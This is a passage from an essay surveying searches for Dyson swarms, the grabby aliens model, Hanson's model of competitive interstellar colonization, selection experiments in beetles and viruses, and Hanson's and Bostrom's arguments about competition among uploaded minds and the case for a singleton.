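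Curtis and colleagues could explain the light of every real galaxy without a swarm. From this, they calculated with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.6 percent of similar galaxies have swarms covering a quarter of their starlight, and fewer than 14.6 percent have swarms covering a twentieth. The second limit is looser because they would have missed many of the smaller swarms. Both limits assume that the swarms are at about room temperature.

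Finding colder galaxies requires a different search. Curtis and colleagues describe Brian Lacki's 2016 search for galaxies wrapped entirely in a screen only slightly warmer than empty space. He found none among roughly three million, but his result doesn't rule out galaxies that are partly covered or warmer.

The results are strong evidence against common, thorough, galaxy-wide expansion, but they provide almost no evidence about city-states. Curtis and colleagues imagined an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, using their method to study the Sun's surroundings. A complete Dyson swarm around the Sun would be about ten times too faint to notice. The astronomer would be confident of a detection only after humanity had covered the equivalent of every star within 15 to 30 light years.

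### Searches for a single swarm

Ćirković expected city-states to be nearly invisible, because wasted energy makes a civilization conspicuous. A city glows at night when seen from space because its street lamps throw light upwards, where nobody needs it. Better lamps would reduce the light that escapes, but they would still turn their electricity into heat. A civilization that used every photon from its star would likewise turn that energy into heat.

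A city-state could make its heat harder to see by giving it off at a lower temperature, but this requires a larger surface. A complete swarm around the Sun at the distance of the Earth would glow at about 390 K if it radiated only outwards. To cool to 50 K, it would have to be 62 times as far out, about twice the distance of Neptune, and a signal would take 17 hours to cross it. A city-state that uses all the energy of a sunlike star therefore can't be both compact and cold.

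Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, searches for swarms around individual stars. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) began with about five million stars within 300 parsecs, or 980 light years. They combined visible-light measurements from the European satellite Gaia with infrared data from WISE and a ground-based survey, and compared the stars with 220,745 computer models of a star behind a partial swarm. The modelled swarms blocked at least a tenth of the star's light and had temperatures from 100 to 700 K. After removing poor matches, stars in dusty nebulae, weak signals and images with obvious problems, they had seven candidates, all M dwarfs, the small, cool type that makes up most of the galaxy's stars.

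Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in the project's third paper, examined the seven stars and three similar ones whose infrared signals had been too weak for the original list. In mass, size and surface gravity, they looked like ordinary mature M dwarfs, not young stars, which often have warm dust around them. This ruled out some explanations for the extra infrared light but did not establish its cause.

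Most of the excess infrared light probably comes from galaxies far behind the stars. WISE blurs its longer-wavelength images over 6 to 12 arcseconds, so light from a distant galaxy wrapped in hot dust can blend with light from a star that appears close to it in the sky. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) report in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* that radio observations had already traced candidate G's excess to such a galaxy. They checked the other nine candidates against older images and found strong evidence of the same problem for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and marginal evidence for E, F, H and J. Only candidates D and I showed no obvious sign.

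Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) then reported, in the fourth Hephaistos paper, much sharper observations of D and E from the James Webb Space Telescope. Each star has a galaxy about one arcsecond away on the sky, and that galaxy supplies the extra infrared light. So D, which had looked uncontaminated in archival data, was a false alarm too.

Suazo and colleagues had considered this possibility in 2024 and thought it could explain only a minority of their candidates. They estimated that a given star had about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of lying in front of a suitable galaxy, which gives two or three chance alignments among the 200,000 or so stars that WISE had detected at its longer wavelengths. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE may have detected some of those stars only because there was a galaxy behind them. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives 60 alignments.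 They consider that figure unrealistic too, since other steps in the search would have caught many of those galaxies, but it shows how easily seven could have gone unnoticed.

No candidate has turned out to be a swarm, and several still await sharp images. Even if none of them is a swarm, the search will not have ruled out Ćirković's city-states, because it started from stars that Gaia had detected. A swarm that captured 99 percent of its star's light would make the star a hundred times fainter, and one that captured all of it, as his definition requires, would hide the star completely.

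Earlier searches looked for complete swarms with a less sensitive infrared satellite. Griffith and colleagues report that Richard Carrigan examined 11,000 infrared sources in 2009 and found only a few weak candidates, most of which were probably dusty stars. There are therefore almost no galactic empires in the part of the sky we can search, but there is little evidence about city-states.

### Restraint, rarity and late arrival

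Ćirković took the absence of Type III civilizations as support for his model, though he admitted it was not conclusive. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first, and at least three explanations lead us to expect this absence. Civilizations may be common but restrained, they may be so rare that none has arisen nearby, or they may have started too recently to have spread far or for their light to have reached us.

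Ćirković found rarity hard to accept on this scale, because we would have to be alone among a huge number of galaxies as well as in our own. But nobody knows how likely intelligent life is on a suitable planet, and if the chance is small enough, even billions of galaxies could be empty. Late arrival is hard to explain because the typical Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is 1.8 billion years older than ours, according to an estimate by Charles Lineweaver that Ćirković cites. Many civilizations should therefore have had a long head start, unless something held them all back, such as bursts of radiation that once sterilized much of the galaxy.

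Of the explanations for the silence, restraint requires the most agreement among civilizations. Suppose 1,000 civilizations have had time to fill their galaxies, and each has a 1 percent chance of trying. The chance that none tries is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of silence, each would need less than a 0.07 percent chance of trying. If there has been only one such civilization, a 1 percent chance of trying leaves a 99 percent chance of silence. So the more civilizations there are, the more uniform their restraint must be to explain the silence. We can't tell from the silence alone whether there are many restrained civilizations or few of any kind.

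### Grabby aliens

Hanson and three colleagues accept that expanders exist and explain why we haven't seen them. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), they distinguished quiet aliens from loud ones, which Hanson also calls grabby. Loud aliens expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilizations from arising there, while quiet aliens do none of this.

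The argument begins with how early humanity seems to have appeared. If intelligence requires several very unlikely steps, such as the origin of life and of complex cells, the chance of completing *n* of them by a given time grows roughly as that time to the power of *n*. With six steps, doubling the time makes success about 64 times as likely. Since small stars can shine for trillions of years, most civilizations should appear far in the future, yet humanity appeared less than 14 billion years after the Big Bang. Grabby aliens would explain this because no new civilization can arise once they have filled the universe, so any that do arise must be early.

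They would also be hard to see coming. Suppose a group starts a billion light years away and expands at 90 percent of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, light from the first changes it makes would reach us after a billion years, and the colonists would arrive about 110 million years later. We would see no sign of them for most of their journey. If they moved at half the speed of light, we would have a billion years to notice them. Hanson and his colleagues took our not seeing anyone as evidence that grabby aliens move fast.

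When they fitted the model to the dates of the hard steps on Earth and to the absence of visible civilizations in our sky, they estimated that grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. With expanders so sparse, G-HAT's 100,000 galaxies could easily contain none.

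The estimate depends on humanity being early. If planets around small, long-lived stars are poor places for intelligence, our appearing this soon is much less surprising. The estimate also assumes we are a typical civilization, which is hard to justify from a sample of one.

If the model is right, a galaxy with many quiet civilizations is unlikely. Hanson and his colleagues assumed that loud civilizations develop from quiet ones. They calculated that if even one other quiet civilization has ever existed in the Milky Way, fewer than about 1 in 10,000 quiet civilizations become loud. Ćirković does think that vanishingly few paths lead to empire. But for city-states to be common in our galaxy, nearly all of them would have to refrain from expanding for as long as they lasted, and so would every colony and breakaway group they produced.

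## Hanson's frontier: why a few expanders could undo everyone else's restraint

Long before he proposed the grabby aliens model, Hanson asked in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) who would end up at the front of a wave of colonists spreading from star to star. He concluded that the fastest would, whatever the first colonists wanted, and that the fastest are those who spend nearly everything they find on reaching the next star. Even if almost everyone prefers to go slowly and leave most things alone, a few who don't could take the rest of the galaxy. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson wrote that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate "become outnumbered by others".

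In March 1999, Hanson told a mailing list that the journal Icarus had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper. He was still citing it as a working paper in 2008, when he retold the argument without equations in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a chapter of the book *Year Million*. A hardscrapple life is tough and without luxuries.

### Seeds and oases

In Hanson's model, useful resources lie in scattered oases, such as stars, separated by nearly empty space. A colony begins when a seed lands at an oasis. The seed may be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship, and it carries what it needs to turn raw material into a working economy. When the colony has grown enough, it launches its own seeds, most of which break down or hit something on the way. The first seed to reach an oasis gets it, because Hanson saw no way to enforce a claim to an empty star against ships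 moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

The colonists choose how long to grow, how many seeds to launch, how far and fast to send them, and how well to protect them. Their average speed is the length of one hop divided by the time between one landing and the next, which includes the years of growth and flight.

For example, suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light and nine out of ten fail in every ten light years. A colony can launch 10 seeds after 40 years of growth, 100 after 60, 1,000 after 100 and 10,000 after 200. Each further tenfold increase takes longer because the colony uses up its best resources first. The colony sends its seeds as far as it can while still expecting one to survive.

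| Years of growth | Seeds launched | Length of hop (light years) | Years in flight | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 16.7% |
| 60 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 20.0% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 30 | 60 | 18.8% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 40 | 80 | 14.3% |

Colonists who launch after 60 years move fastest. Those who launch earlier make short hops and spend too much time starting again, while those who wait longer lose more time than the extra seeds save. Hanson derived the general result that if seeds fail at a constant rate per light year, colonists at the front don't launch until growth at their oasis has started to slow.

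Hanson also found that, at the very front, on average only one seed from each oasis survives to found a new colony. If two or more regularly survived, the colonists could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, and those who did would become the new front. He compared this to plants, which may scatter thousands of seeds and on average replace themselves with one.

Colonists at the front will also spend a lot of resources on better seeds. Armour that halves the failure rate lets 10 seeds replace 100 over 20 light years, so the colony in the example would spend up to ten times as much on each armoured seed. The advantage grows with the number of seeds. Hanson calculated that a million seeds that penetrate twice as far are worth a trillion plain ones.

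Suppose a colony spends half its resources on something else, such as art or a nature reserve. With 50 seeds instead of 100, it can expect one to survive only if the hop is 17 light years or shorter, and its average speed falls from 20 percent of the speed of light to 18. A colony that diverts just 1 percent of its resources loses only about 0.13 percent of its speed. But by the time the leaders have travelled 100,000 light years, it is 130 light years behind, and other colonies have already claimed the best stars it reaches.

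The expanders can win this race without attacking anybody, because they can take any star that others leave alone. Hanson allowed that colonists at the front could find value, nobility and happiness in their lives, but he expected them to live like most wild animals, or like most people in history, rather than like "a few idle gods".

Colonists who fall behind have reason to gamble, for example by giving up a reliable middle speed for a small chance of going much faster. Hanson also thought an intense race could favour extreme cooperation within what he called threads, groups of related colonies that keep outsiders away and avoid sending their seeds to the same oasis. Selection in this race can therefore reward good behaviour towards allies, but it does so because cooperating colonies expand faster.

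### What the fire leaves behind

Hanson compared the wave of colonization to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry want resources that support rapid growth, and capturing most of a star's light or mining the star itself may take too long to interest them. In the 1998 paper, those who fall behind try to catch up with the front, so very few remain to use what it left. Hanson suggested that such a wave might have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago and missed the solar system.

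Whether a wave of colonists would destroy a planet like the Earth therefore depends on whether they would use up its material to keep expanding. They might use asteroids first, since launching material from them takes much less energy. But Hanson acknowledged that slower colonists could follow the first wave and use what it left behind, and he thought that leaving them out might be the paper's most serious gap. They need not be far behind. A wave moving at 79 percent of the first one's speed covers about half as much space in the same time, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

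The idea that an earlier wave of colonists passed through is hard to test. If one did, there should be a distant wall of activity, a local shortage of whatever supports the fastest growth, and perhaps the remains of mines, launchers and failed seeds. But the wall could be extremely far away, and astronomers can't easily recognise a shortage without knowing what colonists use.

By 2008, Hanson pictured more life in the region behind the front. Colonists could leave a tiny fraction of their resources to people who wanted to settle down and still stay competitive, because selection works only weakly against such a small loss. Even if settlers stayed at only a few oases, their descendants could fill the others. Hanson called the settlers' habits "somewhat arbitrary" because the race would not have selected them, so they could include a love of forests.

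Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested something similar on a mailing list in March 1998. He thought the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between competing regions, so their interiors could remain relatively untouched. Hanson doubted they would stay untouched for very long, but said somebody would have to work out a model. Hanson's later chapter is somewhat closer to Dai's view, although the interiors it describes are full of settlers rather than left wild.

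The chapter also assumes that capturing a settled oasis takes far more resources than defending it, so the first residents can keep it indefinitely. This would favor the Earth, because its inhabitants were there before the wave began. A solar system of restrained posthumans could keep its planet while expanders took everything else. Hanson allowed that long-distance weapons might destroy an oasis, but the attackers would not gain its resources that way. Expanders who start inside the solar system, such as Moravec's orphaned machines, are more dangerous because they don't have to cross interstellar space to reach the Earth.

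### Seven assumptions and a 5 percent chance

Hanson described his assumptions as strong. The main ones are:

- Nothing travels faster than light, and technology has stopped improving and is about equally available to everyone.
- Useful resources are concentrated in oases, and colonists gain little by developing several together.
- Resources that colonists use for growth and launches are not quickly available for anything else.
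- Travel between stars is possible but risky, so colonists cross the galaxy in many short hops.
- Capturing a settled oasis costs more than it yields.
- Colonists differ in what they want, and their descendants resemble them over many generations.
- Nobody coordinates the colonists on a large scale.

Hanson estimated "at least a 5 percent chance" that the package of seven assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years. If the assumptions were independent, each would need a probability of about 65 percent to make the package 5 percent likely. If each had even odds, the package would be less than 1 percent likely. The probability could be higher than this calculation suggests, because the assumptions aren't fully independent (a strict speed limit also makes coordination harder) and Hanson asked only that they hold approximately, for a small minority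 of descendants. Even so, 5 percent is not obviously too low.

The other 95 percent includes futures in which humanity dies out and others in which attackers can easily capture settled planets. The Earth is worse off in those futures than in Hanson's, so they do not count toward the hopeful picture.

The short hops matter because selection needs many generations to work. In hops of 20 light years, colonists take 5,000 generations to cross the galaxy. *Space races* contrasts this with a model of long-range settlement, where there are few generations and competition might lead to different strategies. If a seed could fly straight to a distant galaxy, the values of whoever launched it might arrive almost unchanged. That would help either careful guardians or determined expanders, depending on who launched first.

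Deliberate planning could also partly replace selection. Hanson noted that some colonists might want to win the race above all else and would calculate the fastest strategy for themselves. If there were enough of them at the start, the front could behave as he predicted without thousands of generations of selection to weed out everyone else.

### Hanson's reply to Ćirković

Ćirković expected posthumans to stop expanding because they would lose the biological motives for it. Hanson replied in *Biting Evolution Bullets* (2008), partly in response to the novelist Charlie Stross, who had used Ćirković's paper to dispute the idea that any species able to explore deep space will colonize it. Hanson borrowed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "bullet biters" for people who accept the uncomfortable implications of well-supported theories. He thought Ćirković was avoiding such an implication,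 because Ćirković noted that some other kind of evolution might be possible but offered no calculation to show that it would lead to restraint.

Hanson's main objection was that "there can be genes without DNA". He had explained this more fully in a message to Robert Bradbury, who believed that intelligent civilizations would direct their own evolution and mostly choose the same direction. Hanson (2003) answered that genes are whatever physically codes for behaviour and passes to descendants, which for uploads that copy themselves would include their memories. A mind that redesigns itself still has some way of deciding what to change, and if its descendants inherit that method, selection can act on it. Hanson suspected Bradbury of mistaking his own wishes for those of advanced life in general.

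Hanson also knew of no calculation showing that selection favours putting all computing in one place. The delays that Ćirković cited limit how large a mind can be but not how many minds can exist.

Hanson is right that selection doesn't end when minds stop being biological. But selection needs variation that persists, which he has to assume in his chapter. A civilization that copied its values almost perfectly and checked every colony might leave very little variation for selection to act on. Ćirković suggested that vanishingly few paths lead to expansion, but that is little comfort if one civilization on such a path can fill a galaxy.

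### The remaining 1 percent

*Transcend Or Die*, a follow-up post on the same blog, puts the point more bluntly: "Evolution is not a game you can win by forfeiting." It compares giving up expansion to committing suicide, since people who do either only select against themselves. The post argues that if 99 percent of a species stops expanding, that group will soon make up only 1 percent of it.

According to the post, the restrained can either persuade the expanders to change or kill them, and either method has to work on all of them. If 1 percent of the expanders remain, they regain their former numbers after about 6.64 doublings. A future without expanders would therefore need a ruthless law, "Transcend – Or Die", enforced on every young civilization before it could grow.

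A population growing 2 percent a year doubles every 35 years and grows about a hundredfold (6.64 doublings) in about 233 years. If 1 percent of a population grows at that rate while the other 99 percent stays the same size, the two groups are equal after 232 years. After 464 years, the restrained group is only 1 percent of the total, although its size has not changed.

These figures assume that the expanders keep doubling at a constant rate, but the speed of light would eventually prevent that, as in Tipler's scenario. If they spread at a steady speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, so it becomes a hundred times as large only once they have been expanding for 4.64 times as long. A group that has spread for 10,000 years would need another 36,400 years, not 233.

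Slower growth does not change who gets to an empty star first. Suppose a cautious group spreads at 80 percent of the speed of light, and expanders leave from the same place a century later at 81 percent. The cautious group reaches everything within about 6,500 light years first, and the expanders reach everything beyond that first. If defenders have the advantage over attackers, the cautious group could keep its territory for good, but most of the galaxy would go to the expanders.

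The expanders also need resources, which others may already own. Fast reproduction alone isn't enough to displace others; mosquitoes breed much faster than people but have not replaced them. If the restrained majority holds nearly everything in the solar system and can defend it, the remaining 1 percent can't become a hundred times as numerous without taking resources from the majority or leaving the solar system.

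But restraint may mean leaving territory unclaimed, and the majority would not control that territory. To protect an empty star system from expanders, the majority would have to claim and guard it while leaving most of it unused. In Hanson's model, an oasis can defend itself only if colonists have developed it to some extent, so each reserve would need a settlement of some size. The settlers could still leave the system's planets wild.

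Policing doesn't have to stop every expander either, as long as it continues. If the expanders grow by 2 percent a year and the police stop 2 percent of them each year, their numbers stay about the same. A campaign that misses 1 percent also works if the police repeat it every 230 years, which is about how long the survivors would take to regain their original numbers. Slowing their growth to 0.5 percent a year would extend that recovery to about 920 years, even if the police stopped no one else in the meantime.

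The police could also stay far ahead while using few resources themselves. Suppose a region has enough resources for 40 doublings from a newcomer's starting size. Police that stop growing after 33 doublings use less than 1 percent of those resources but have more than eight billion times as much as the newcomer. It would hardly matter, then, if the newcomer escaped notice for one doubling period and, as the post warns, had twice the resources to defend itself.

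Repeated policing selects for expanders who are good at hiding, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Policing also works only on expanders the police can reach, and they may not be able to reach any at the frontier.

### When coordination is still possible

Hanson thinks restraint might hold if people organize it in time. The crucial period begins when competitive colonization of other stars first becomes possible. While the economy near the Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, anyone who leaves against the rules can expect richer and more advanced pursuers. As growth and innovation slow, pursuers lose this advantage. Once enough colonists with different aims are moving away fast enough, the civilization they left can no longer influence them with threats or rewards, and competition would be beyond its control.

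Suppose deserters leave at 50 percent of the speed of light and don't stop, and the police follow a century later. If the police can travel at 60 percent by then, they catch the deserters after 500 years of pursuit, 300 light years from home. If they can manage only 51 percent, they need 5,000 years, and if they are still limited to 50 percent, they never catch up.

Hanson's model gives some reason to think the most competitive colonists would not leave early, because they do best by waiting for growth at home to slow. Until then, the police can overtake anyone who leaves sooner. But the police lose that advantage as growth slows, so the most competitive colonists would want to leave at about the time when nobody could stop them.

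This period could also be short. Judging from earlier jumps in growth, Hanson thought the economy might start doubling every two weeks sometime this century. At that rate, a hundred doublings would take less than four years, so growth might reach physical limits soon after it sped up.

Coordination would also require a great deal of central power. Hanson's extreme example is a strong government that lasts for a million years and gives every colonist nearly the same personality. The colonists would have to keep their neighbours, their descendants and their own future selves from diverging further.

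Hanson called Ćirković's argument that empire leads to tyranny "exactly backward", because expansion doesn't require a strong government but a lasting ban on it does. He thought preventing the cosmic wildfire might be worth the risk of totalitarianism, but was "far from sure". Both men identified real dangers. An army raised for conquest could turn on the people it serves, and so could a police force that watches every colony.

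A government might need less power if it had to control only launches. How intrusive its inspections would be depends on how small a working seed can be. At a tenth of the speed of light, a 50,000-tonne battleship has as much kinetic energy as humanity now uses in about 36 years, and inspectors would surely notice somebody gathering that much. A pollen grain weighing ten billionths of a gram would have about one food calorie. The launcher would use more than that, and so small a seed might never survive the journey. If it could survive, inspectors might have to watch every laboratory in the solar system.

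Even a successful government of this kind, a singleton within its own territory, might meet rivals from elsewhere. Hanson told Bradbury that a single power on Earth could decide who lived and died there, but selection might still determine how much of the universe came to resemble that power.

### Beetles that ate the young

Biologists have tested in the laboratory whether selection can produce restraint. In the 1960s, some believed that animals held back their breeding to keep their group from running out of food. In *Group selection among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), Michael Wade tried to select for population size directly. He kept many small, separate populations of flour beetles, each founded with 16 adults. Every 37 days he counted the adults and started a new round. In one treatment the largest populations supplied the founders for the next round, and in another the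 smallest did. In the control, every population founded one successor, whatever its size.

The treatments diverged within three or four rounds, and at times the selected populations differed from the controls by more than 200 percent. The control populations fell from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds, as individual beetles competed within each population. So selection between populations could work against strong selection within them.

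In *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, used Wade's beetle experiment to warn against expecting evolution to choose the solutions that people like. When beetles were selected for small populations, the adults ate eggs and larvae, particularly female larvae. Yudkowsky's account is a little too simple, because Wade also found changes in fertility, development time and body weight. But cannibalism did help to produce the differences in population size, and it was not the peaceful restraint that some people had expected.

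Wade acted like a government that rewards colonies for staying small. The experiment suggests that such a government could get small colonies even if competition within them favored growth, but it would also have to care how they stayed small. A colony might kill half of each generation, or hide some of its population from the inspectors. Unlike beetles, minds that plan could decide to do something kinder, such as having fewer children, but they could also look for loopholes on purpose.

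### Viruses that spared their hosts

A second experiment is more favorable to restraint. For *Local migration promotes competitive restraint in a host–pathogen 'tragedy of the commons'* (2006), Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew the bacterium *E. coli* and T4, a virus that kills it, in 192 small wells. Every 12 hours, a robot moved a tenth of the contents of each well into fresh liquid. When the virus reached a well full of bacteria, it multiplied and killed them. Without new hosts, it was diluted with each transfer until it disappeared and bacteria could return.

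The robot also carried a little material between wells. "Rapacious" viruses evolved in the treatment where this material could come from any well, while "prudent" viruses prevailed where it came only from neighbouring wells. Rapacious viruses displaced prudent ones when the two shared a well, but prudent viruses produced more offspring when they had the bacteria to themselves.

Local migration explains the difference. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly is soon surrounded by exhausted wells and can't reach better ones. Viruses that kill more slowly last longer, so they are more likely to still be there when bacteria return to a neighbouring well. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of research on parasites, found broad agreement among theorists that restricted movement favours less harmful parasites for much the same reason.

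Colonists at Hanson's frontier differ from the viruses under local migration, even though they too spread by short hops, in their case between neighbouring stars. The robot kept supplying fresh liquid and the bacteria kept coming back, so rapacious viruses had to live amid the damage they had done. Colonists at an expanding front leave the damage behind and always have more unused stars ahead.

The experiment applies better once the galaxy is full and nobody can move to empty territory. Even then, it matters whether the resources renew. Sunlight keeps arriving, so a colony that uses it steadily could outlast one that wrecks its collectors in a rush. But a planet doesn't grow back after somebody has turned it into seeds and launched them.

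Rapacious variants can also do a lot of damage before they fail. In the computer model in *Dynamics and genealogy of strains in spatially extended host pathogen models*, strains that spread at a moderate rate dominate in the long run, but fast-spreading mutants keep appearing. These mutants multiply for many generations, then die out because they have used up the hosts around them. If similar expanders had a planet in their path, their later extinction would not help it.

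Minds that plan might escape the trap that holds back rapacious viruses. A rapacious colony could foresee exhausting the stars around it and send seeds across the gap to richer regions, which would bring back the unrestricted migration that favoured rapacity in the wells. Prudent colonies could also plan ahead by warning one another, refusing to let such seeds land and defending their neighbours, rather than waiting for the rapacious to run out of stars.

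## Adopt or die out: Bostrom's and Assadi's accounts of competitive pressure

Colonists at Hanson's frontier compete for empty stars, but people who stay at home compete too, for customers, jobs and allies. If a new technology gives its users an edge, everyone else may have to adopt it, even if they would all have preferred that nobody did.

Suppose ten lawyers divide 1,000 units of income in proportion to the work they do, and each has a hobby worth 20 to her. Each earns 100, so she has 120 in all. A brain implant takes away the hobby and lets its user do 50 percent more work. The first lawyer to install it earns 143, which more than makes up for losing the hobby. Once nine of them have it, the tenth earns only 69 and has 89 with her hobby, so she installs it as well. Now all ten earn 100 again and nobody has a hobby. They would have agreed to ban the implant, but without a ban each does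 better by using it, whatever the others do.

The tenth lawyer could refuse the implant and live on 69. But if lawyers with implants train more apprentices, or can copy themselves, lawyers who refuse become rare even if nobody changes their mind.

Transhumanists usually defend enhancement as a free choice. Alexander Thomas, an academic critic of transhumanism, argues that it would be compulsory in practice, because anyone who declined would have to compete with people who had accepted.

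Compulsion is not always bad, though. Most countries force children to go to school, and most adults are glad they can read. It matters whether the benefit lasts once everybody has it. A treatment that prevents illness leaves everyone healthier, while the lawyers' implant gives nobody a lasting advantage. An authority that controls the prize can also forbid the enhancement. Sports bodies forbid steroids and, though they don't catch every cheat, they can test athletes and decide who competes, but no similar body controls the world's labour market.

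### Hanson's upload economy

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considered what would happen if workers could copy themselves. He assumed that scientists would upload brains before they built human-level AI. AI has since advanced much faster than uploading, so that order now looks unlikely. But his argument depends mainly on cheap copying, and people can copy AI systems too.

His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is offered payment for a copy of herself. She doesn't care whether more people like her exist, so she asks only whether the copy would find its life worth living. It might, even if it had to borrow the money for its computer and repay the loan from its wages. She accepts, and she and her copies keep accepting such offers until competition has pushed wages down to the least they will work for.

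Most uploads might refuse to be copied, but copies of a few could supply the whole market. If one lawyer's copies doubled every month, there would be about a million of them after 20 months, compared with about 1.3 million lawyers in the United States. Many human lawyers would lose their jobs even though there would be more lawyers than ever, a large share of them copies of one person.

Selection would then change what the typical upload wants. The most common uploads would be capable people who "value life even when life is hard", and lenders would speed this up by seeking them out, since they are the most likely to repay. Selection would also change attitudes to death. Suppose a venture might pay very well, but the copy that tries it will probably run out of money and lose its computer. An upload who thinks of this as death will decline, while one who thinks it no worse than forgetting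 a drunken party will accept and will have more copies whenever the gamble succeeds.

Hanson expected selection to favour uploads who got the highest long-term return on their investments, which would leave little room for luxuries, or for children, who take decades to raise and train. Uploads who copied themselves just because they liked having copies would grow in number at first but decline later.

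He thought nearly everyone could still end up better off. Total wealth would rise, and humans who owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and keep getting richer. *Racing Toward the Spike* also quotes him as saying that uploads who limit their copying might turn a nest egg into "fabulous wealth", and takes this as an economist's answer to how fast uploads would fill their new world. In the 1994 essay he told people who would not copy themselves to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage". Such people could afford to buy a forest and leave it alone, but they would need the much larger population around them to keep respecting their property.

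The bioethicist James Hughes objected that most people own little capital and have no reason to trust that they would share in the gains. In Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, he proposed redistribution, limits on copying and new labour laws. These laws would cap the working week at 50 hours, even if everyone took drugs to stay alert, and require uploads to spend at least 30 percent of their computing time on their own enrichment.

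Hanson replied with an example of how employers could evade a minimum wage. Suppose it costs $1 a year to run an upload and the legal minimum wage is $100. A business that needs 10,000 workers would legally have to pay $1 million a year. Its owner could instead run 10,000 secret copies of himself for $10,000, and the copies would not report him. To enforce the law, inspectors might have to check every computer able to run an upload, and no country could remain a "free wage zone". The two men agreed that this enforcement would require global governance.

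Inspectors would not have to catch every cheater. The owner saves $990,000 a year by cheating, so if he has a one in ten chance of being caught, a fine of more than $9.9 million would make cheating unprofitable on average. Such a fine deters only people who have that much to lose. Hanson's selected uploads may own very little, and the threat of deleting a few copies would hardly frighten them.

Hanson and Hughes also disagreed about whether the crowded, low-wage world would be bad. Hanson thinks it is good to create lives worth living, so he considers it a serious loss if a law prevents vast numbers of them. Hughes thinks that only people who already exist have rights, and that limits on copying would make perfect sense.

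### Minds that give up consciousness or fun

Hanson's uploads are poor, but they want to live. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asked whether competition could remove what makes life worth living.

In Bostrom's first scenario, uploads outsource parts of their thinking, much as they do in Moravec's cyberspace. They might start with arithmetic and language, and eventually pay specialist modules to make decisions about their own lives. Anyone who keeps a whole mind is like a hobbyist who grows her own vegetables: she enjoys it, but she is less efficient and slowly falls behind her competitors. The economy might end up as a network of modules, none of them conscious. Bostrom compared these modules with companies, which people close without guilt when they are no longer useful, because a company has no feelings. This society could be extremely rich, but "there would be nobody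 there to benefit from it".

In the second scenario, the workers are still conscious, but humour, love, games and art have disappeared because selection favours those who do only dull work. They might spend their lives improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Bostrom calls beings who keep both consciousness and these interests "eudaemonic agents". He considered whether they might survive because showing off is useful. A peacock's heavy tail proves that he is healthy enough to carry it, and a person's jokes and parties may advertise intelligence or wealth. Advanced minds might keep their fun for the same reason. But uploads don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly, which might take much less effort than having it prove itself by writing poems. Some displays are also pure waste, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed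 at potlatch ceremonies by destroying their own wealth.

The first scenario works only if minds can easily be divided into modules. Bostrom admitted that modules might have to be fitted together so carefully that whole, roughly human-sized minds would remain the most efficient. Nobody knows whether something could do everything a conscious mind does without being conscious, either. If it couldn't, competition would tend to preserve consciousness. The second scenario is harder to dismiss. Tired and miserable workers make mistakes, so employers have a reason to allow some rest and pleasure, but only as much as raises output.

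### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom thought wealth would not protect eudaemonic agents for long. Average incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations. He attributed this to people wanting fewer children than they could support and to children taking years to grow up, both of which may change. Uploads could copy themselves in moments, and selection would favour those who wanted to. If a state guaranteed every upload an income and let them copy freely, it would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew.

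Good intentions could be lost in a similar way. Uploads could check each copy for errors before running it, but minds also change when they learn, upgrade themselves or join with other minds. Suppose 1 percent of eudaemonic agents lose their old interests in each round of copying, and nobody regains them. After 100 rounds 37 percent are left, and after 500 rounds fewer than 1 percent. At one round a week, 500 rounds take less than ten years. Even perfect copying would not be enough, because some people alive today would happily give up their leisure to get ahead, and their copies would multiply.

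Bostrom also doubted that a free market would save the eudaemonic way of life. More productive rivals could steal from eudaemonic agents or lobby governments for laws that favour themselves. Each person also has little reason to pay for something that benefits everybody, as with the mirrors that Lovelock's machines might put up. If a dollar given to preserve this way of life does $100 of good, spread evenly over a million people, the giver gets back a hundredth of a cent.

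Bostrom therefore proposed changing what competition rewards. A government could tax outsourced thinking and subsidize whole minds, while still allowing mindless machines that do useful work and don't crowd anyone out. But a single country could not keep this up, because countries without the tax would grow faster, and selection would resume between countries. It might even drop the policy early, foreseeing that it would fall behind. He concluded that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. To keep its colonies loyal, it could put off settling space until it knew how to make all colonists and their descendants want to obey its basic laws.

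Bostrom's own paper contains a possible way around this. In a war over resources, coalitions would recruit whoever was useful, eudaemonic or not. Advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance and prove that they had, in which case eudaemonic members of the winning side would be safe for good. Bostrom thought this route wasteful and dangerous, and the victorious alliance would be a kind of singleton anyway.

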